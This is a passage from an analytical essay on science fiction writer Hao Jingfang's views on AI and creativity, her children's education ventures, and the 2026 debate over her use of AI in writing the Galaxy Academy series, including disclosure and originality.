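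Hao had imagined a similar reaction in "Where Are You", another story in the book. Ren Yi's company sells a program called Doppelganger, which copies its owner's voice and personality to stand in when the owner is busy. During a quarrel it comforts Ren Yi's girlfriend, Susu, before he can speak. Susu thinks this only makes him seem insincere, and few customers want the program.

The two sets of experiments suggest that Hao was wrong about the skill but may have been right that people would still be wanted. AI can write what an understanding person would write, often better than people do, but many of us want the words to come from someone who means them. That preference could weaken as people get used to AI. Hao told 周怿培 and colleagues (2026), in *雨果奖得主郝景芳回应质疑*, that AI was a partner who really listened to her, and that she found it heart-warming to watch it design things for her. None of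 this shows whether AI feels anything, because ratings measure a reply's effect on the reader, and Chen Da could have been rated highly with or without feelings.

### What Hao wants schools to do

Hao proposes lessons in creative thinking and a way to bring them to every child. Hao wrote in June 2017 that psychologists have found common traits in how creative people think, although people usually consider creativity a gift that few have. The main trait is the ability to move between divergent and convergent thinking, which a class can practise. For example, pupils asked how to keep a playground dry might first list every method they can think of, including silly ones, and then work out which the school could build and afford. Hao wants teachers to ask more open questions and encourage independent solutions, in a repeating cycle of exploring, studying and creating.

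Hao told RADII that Chinese public education was too repressive and focused too much on one right answer. In her own classes for children, she planned to listen, encourage and criticise little. This suits divergent thinking and probably helps shy children. But convergent thinking consists largely of criticism, because most ideas won't work and have to be rejected. The research on AI's ideas suggests that convergent thinking deserves at least as much practice as divergent thinking.

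There is good evidence that training helps. In *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) combined 169 studies from five decades and found that training improved creative performance by about half a standard deviation on average. The gain fell to about 0.3 standard deviations after they corrected for successful studies being more likely to be published. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile, which is worthwhile but far from Hao's 99 points. Hao may be right that schools can teach creativity, but most pupils could still fall short of what she now thinks it takes to be safe.

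The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested the creative thinking of 15-year-olds for *PISA 2022 Results (Volume III)* (2024). The tasks included writing, drawing and solving social and scientific problems. Students who said their teachers encouraged original answers scored slightly higher than others, even after the OECD adjusted for their reading and mathematics scores. Hao would expect this, although more creative students may also notice or attract more encouragement.

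Family background made a larger difference. In OECD countries, students from advantaged homes scored on average about 9.5 points higher than disadvantaged students on a 60-point scale. That gap is larger than the 8 points between Singapore, which came top, and the OECD average. The link with family background was weaker than in mathematics, reading or science, so a school system that valued creative thinking more might be a little fairer, though richer children would still start ahead.

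Hao wrote that education had become an expensive commodity that elites use to keep their position, and that new kinds of lessons must reach children whatever their family's status. She proposed using technology to do this, through free or cheap internet courses, AI that helps students learn by themselves, and a new low-cost system for training teachers. She and her friends launched WePlan, a programme to develop creative lessons and share them in this way. Zong describes it as a public education project to prepare young people in China for the era of AI.

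Hao's other education venture is Tongxing Academy (童行学院). Huanqiu's *雨果奖得主郝景芳创立的“童行学院”教的是什么?* (2020), a promotional article, lists three online courses:

| Course | Ages | Format | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey Through the World | 3–6 | Audio about countries on each continent | Free |
| Journey of Philosophical Thinking | 4–8 | Audio on 500 big questions under 25 themes | Paid |
| Journey Through Time and Space | 5–9 | 100 interactive game lessons, from the origin of the universe to the human future | Paid |

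The academy aims to develop critical, creative and social thinking. It runs live project classes online, weekend classes in person and holiday camps. Hao says in the article that she wants to lower the threshold of education so that every child has a chance, and children who finish tasks in the free course can earn a code for the philosophy course. But the free course is mostly about countries, while the courses built around big questions and interactive lessons cost money. The academy needs income, and parents are most likely to pay for the lessons closest to Hao's ideal.

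Another difficulty with cheap distribution is that a recording can't respond to each child's answer. It can present an open question to a million children at almost no extra cost, but a child who gets no response learns little about which ideas work. Teachers can respond, but they are expensive. AI could do it cheaply if it can tell a promising idea from one that only sounds good.

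## What does Hao's own use of AI in writing show?

In 2025 Hao began publishing Galaxy Academy (银河学院), a children's science fiction series about a primary school pupil named Ling Xiaobu. Five volumes were out by October 2026. According to Sixth Tone's *Famed Chinese Sci-Fi Writer Sparks Debate Over AI-Written Books*, she wrote the last two with the help of an AI system that uses her earlier books and characters for reference. Her account of this work shows which parts of a creative job she thinks a person should keep. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Hao herself, though, and she told the Yangcheng Evening News that she may go on to promote and teach writing with AI.

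### Half of what?

In early June 2026 an interviewer asked Hao whether she used AI in her writing. China Newsweek's *新书一半内容不是自己写的？* (2026) quotes her as answering that AI's share of the writing in Galaxy Academy "can already reach half". She added that her publisher's editors kept praising her writing that year, and that readers couldn't tell which parts AI had written. By mid-June the remark was trending on the social network Weibo. 周怿培 and colleagues reported that critics accused her of betraying originality and weakening the trust that literature depends on, and that some readers said they felt cheated.

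Reports differ on where she made the remark. China Newsweek traces it to an article that a public social media account posted on 3 June. ITHome's *科幻作家郝景芳承认新书的AI写作比重占到一半* (2026) traces it to a 5 June report by a local news outlet in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, but could no longer find that report. 周怿培 and colleagues say Hao was speaking at an event. All three could be describing one interview, but the context of the quote is hard to check without the original.

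On 16 June Hao told China Newsweek that people had misunderstood her because the first interview was short. The two statements compare as follows.

| | Early June | 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| What AI did half of | The writing | The whole workload, across about 30 steps |
| Who wrote the text | Readers can't tell which parts AI wrote | Hao wrote every line in the end |

The 30 steps are ten stages with three parts each. The first nine stages settle the core of the story, the characters, the conflict, the invented world, what each character does, and the outline. Only the tenth is writing and revising the text, so AI could do half the steps without writing any of it.

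AI did contribute sentences, however. In the same interview, Hao said she has AI imitate her earlier style and write reference passages, which she uses as drafts when she types the text herself. So both statements can be true if writing a line includes rewriting a machine's draft of it. She doesn't say how much of the drafts survives, or how she arrived at 50%. Guangming Online's *知名作家承认用AI写作* (2026) mentions a foreign prizewinner who said in 2024 that about 5% of a novel came word for word from ChatGPT. That much smaller figure also caused an uproar, but it at least measured how much of the text came from AI.

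### Ten props for an escape

Hao told the Yangcheng Evening News how she uses AI when, for example, her hero needs an object to escape. Inventing one used to take her up to a day. Now she asks AI for ten objects that could play a key part in the scene, picks one she likes and develops it to fit her story. The interviewer objected that a writer who starts without any idea and chooses from a list may be relying on a machine with better ideas than her own. Hao replied that nobody uses all ten, that the judgement and taste are the writer's, and that writers also looked for prompts in books or online before AI.

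Hao uses AI in a similar way for factual details. For an episode about Darwin's voyage, she needed to know what the crew ate and wore and what ship they sailed in. Finding this out would once have taken two days. AI now looks up the material and writes a draft, and she checks the facts, keeps what she can use and connects it herself. She also asked a Stanford physics professor whether the series' invented world made sense.

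Hao says a volume of 50,000 or 60,000 Chinese characters used to take her more than two months and now takes about three weeks. She spends about 20% of her writing time on the literary part and 80% on settling the plot, props and other details. If the 20% refers to those three weeks and covers all of the prose, she writes a volume in about four days, or about 13,000 characters a day. A fast typist with a detailed outline could do that, but the drafts must help a lot. She may also count only the more expressive passages as literary.

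Hao writes all the dialogue by hand because she finds AI too direct. It works out what each speaker ultimately wants and has them say it. She told 周怿培 and colleagues that people in a negotiation hide their limits and try to discover the other side's, while AI has them go straight to threats and bribes. Quarrels are harder still, because two people may both long to make up and yet say things that hurt.

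This is a more precise version of her 2017 point about understanding people's inner emotions. It also helps explain why AI can sound compassionate in experiments and still write a poor quarrel, since someone offering comfort usually means to sound comforting. But Hao is describing the tool she uses now, and she gives no reason why a later one couldn't learn to write characters who hide what they want.

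### From ideas to judgement

Hao left the divergent thinking in the escape scene to AI and did the convergent thinking herself. In 2017 she had expected people to do both. She told China Newsweek that when her imagination runs a little dry, she asks AI for ten or twenty ideas and chooses among them.

Hao's use of AI for ideas is a retreat from her earlier position. As recently as 2025, according to Sixth Tone, she wrote that AI is "data-driven" and tends toward "conformity". By August 2026, she was telling 周怿培 and colleagues that it could step outside human habits of thought and produce vivid details that she would not have found. She has good reason to change her mind, since she has now used AI for two books. But in her 2017 forecast she told people to prepare for an AI age by learning to have ideas, and she now gets many of hers from AI.

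Hao now thinks that AI can't help with any step that needs judgement, the ability to decide what is worth making and whether the result is good enough. In her comparison with a food market, the writer picks the ingredients, decides on the dish and stays in charge of the cooking, while AI chops the tomatoes and helps with the frying.

Hao doesn't explain why judgement should remain a human strength for longer than coming up with ideas did. A system that can list ten props can also rank them, and might rank them well. The best support for her view is the gap that Si, Yang and Hashimoto found between how promising AI's research ideas looked and how well they worked, but those ideas came from 2024 models.

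Hao's argument about intention is stronger. She told 周怿培 and colleagues that she isn't worried about AI replacing her, because writing depends so strongly on what the writer intends. An AI might choose a better prop than Hao would, but however good it becomes, it can't settle what Hao wants to tell children, because that is a fact about Hao. But the argument doesn't show whether writers will keep their jobs, because everybody has intentions and a publisher can still prefer a book by someone else or by a machine.

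Hao has also changed her test of originality. The Yangcheng Evening News asked how she could call the system's language her own when the underlying model had learned from everybody's books. She answered that she too had read Hemingway, Dumas and *Dream of the Red Chamber* before writing anything. She called it a double standard to consider a book original when its author had read a thousand others but not when an AI had read ten thousand, and said originality depends on how closely the new work resembles existing ones.

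This is a reasonable test for plagiarism and a good defense of Galaxy Academy, but text written by a machine alone could pass it too. Hao earlier defined creativity as expressing one's feelings, which made the author essential. If originality depends only on how the finished text compares with other texts, she can no longer use it to explain why books need people.

### Ninety points for everyone

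Hao warned in 2017 that AI would widen inequality, but she now hopes it will narrow the gap, at least in writing. She told 周怿培 and colleagues that many people have stories, memories and feelings but struggle to put them into words, and that writing shouldn't be the privilege of a small group. A programmer told the columnist at 职场人类学实验室 about always having lost out for being bad at writing, and now being able to manage it with AI. In *没翻两页就被AI味熏倒*, a feature for the magazine Vista, 王子伊 (2026) mentions a nine-year-old in Beijing who completed a novel with AI in 2024 and earned more than 20,000 yuan in royalties.

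Her remark that AI reaches 90 points but can't replace people who reach 99 suggests the opposite. The hope and the remark are compatible if they are about different things. AI can let nearly everyone write a 90-point story, which is a real gain for someone who wants to record a grandmother's life. But according to the column, value depends on scarcity rather than the amount of labour, and once everyone can write a 90-point story, few people will pay for one. An editor of online fiction quoted by 王子伊 reckons that 19 of every 20 submissions may already come from AI.

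The 90-point stories may also be very similar. Li Sirui, a book editor who spoke to 王子伊, once received a manuscript of nine supposedly true stories by nine authors. Each had its first twist after about 200 characters and its second after about 500. She suspected AI but couldn't prove it.

Judging by Hao's own figures, AI may give the most help to people who are already at the top. If she needs three weeks for a volume that used to take nine, she can write three times as many, but children don't have three times as many hours to read them. A new author would then compete with more books by Hao, who already has a publisher and a Hugo Award.

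It's unclear where the next people with 99 points will come from. Hao learned to write without AI, and she judges the ten props from her experience of inventing many herself. A beginner who has always chosen from lists may have less experience to draw on. Junior programmers face a similar risk. Hao could answer that beginners get more practice with AI because they finish more stories. That may well be true for those who revise what AI gives them. She hasn't said how people who never get past 90 points should make a living.

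### Labels and trust

Galaxy Academy had no notice about AI. China Newsweek suggested to Hao that this had denied readers their right to know and damaged their trust. She replied that she could ask her editor to add a note, as long as it said that AI had taken part in the creation and didn't call the books AI creations. She said she hadn't done so earlier because no law required it. According to Sixth Tone, she has promised to label future books.

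She is right about the law. Gao Cheng, a Beijing lawyer, told 王子伊 that China's 2025 labelling rules cover AI services, online platforms, app stores and their users, but don't clearly cover AI assistance in printed books. A publisher might still commit fraud by selling a fully generated book as the product of its author's years of work. *輸出透明度* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, calls for "output transparency" as a legal standard because people increasingly pass off AI content as human work. Li (2026) reported in *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer* that the 2026 guidelines for the Galaxy Awards, a Chinese science fiction prize unconnected with Hao's series, already mention scrutiny of AI-generated works without proper labels.

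Hao's reply is weaker on trust. She had mentioned that readers couldn't tell which parts AI wrote, as if this were a point in the books' favour. Her critics see it as the problem, because readers then have to rely on the author to tell them. Yin Sheng, a reader who had given a psychiatrist's book to friends before others accused it of sounding like AI, told 王子伊 that a single suspicious passage made her doubt the rest. She said people are moved by a book largely because they believe a particular person is behind it. The doubt does more harm to a psychiatrist's case histories, which are supposed to be true, than to a novel that everyone knows is fiction, but a parent may still buy Galaxy Academy because Hao wrote it.

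By October Hao was saying that labels were fine but useless. She pointed out that AI-made comic dramas are more popular than live-action ones, and that audiences care only whether a show is good. But people who watch those dramas can know that AI made them, so her example supports the view that honest labelling does little harm to a work's reception. It may still do some harm, since in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people found replies to their troubles less supportive when they believed that AI had written them. An author who fears the same reaction has a motive not to disclose using AI.

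The commentator 刘远举 (2026), in *AI辅助写作，为何做得多说得少？*, thinks Hao could be open about using AI without losing much because science fiction readers care mostly about plot and ideas. He thinks a well-known literary novelist would lose far more by admitting to AI's help. But his argument may count against Hao, because she uses AI heavily for ideas and writes the final prose herself. If her readers care mostly about ideas, they have more reason to object than readers who care mostly about prose.

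Chen Qiufan, another Chinese science fiction writer, has used AI in his work since 2017 and says so openly. He has long conversations with it in which it plays a philosopher or a scientist. His novel *Ocean Break* won a Galaxy Award in September 2026 and then the top prize for a novel at the Chinese Nebula Awards, according to China.org.cn's *17th Chinese Nebula Awards honor the year's best amid growing AI tide* (2026). He told Li that AI's text is "too smooth, like glass that leaves no fingerprints", and that good literature needs friction. This is close to Hao's complaint about dialogue, since a quarrel in which nobody says what they mean has that friction. But Chen objects to the smoothness of AI prose in general, while Hao has AI draft passages in her own style and then reworks them.

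### A blind comparison

Hao wants the argument over AI in writing to be settled by the quality of the work. She has proposed a writing contest in which entrants can't say whether they used AI until the winners are known. She would also like to give readers unlabelled books, have them choose the best, and then check whether AI was used.

Her evidence so far is thin. The editors praised the new volumes, but Hao doesn't say whether they knew about the AI, and editors have reasons to praise their authors' work. She also describes a mother telling her child that AI had been used in Galaxy Academy. The child asked what was wrong with that, reread the books and still couldn't tell.

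Hiding the labels would help, because suspicion alone can affect how people read, and guessing is a poor way to find out who wrote something. Many readers are sure that 饭圈纪实, a book about fan culture, came from AI, and it scores 5.1 out of 10 on the review site Douban. Its lead author told 王子伊 that the team had spent five years on fieldwork and hadn't used AI to write it. Li Sirui took one clumsy manuscript for human work because she thought AI wouldn't write so badly.

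A fair test would also need to separate the tool's effect from the writer's skill. If readers preferred Hao's AI-assisted books to books that less talented authors wrote without AI, that would mainly show that Hao writes well. A better test would have the same authors write some stories with AI and some without, in random order, and record how long each took, since speed is the advantage Hao reports most clearly. Readers should judge whole stories, because an opening chapter alone might impress them too easily, much as AI's research proposals did with reviewers.

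Such a test could show that AI makes Hao's books better, or at least no worse, but not whether readers mind her using it. Readers complained about not knowing she had used AI, and the test would also keep this from them. To find out whether they mind, she would have to tell them afterwards and ask whether they would buy the next volume.
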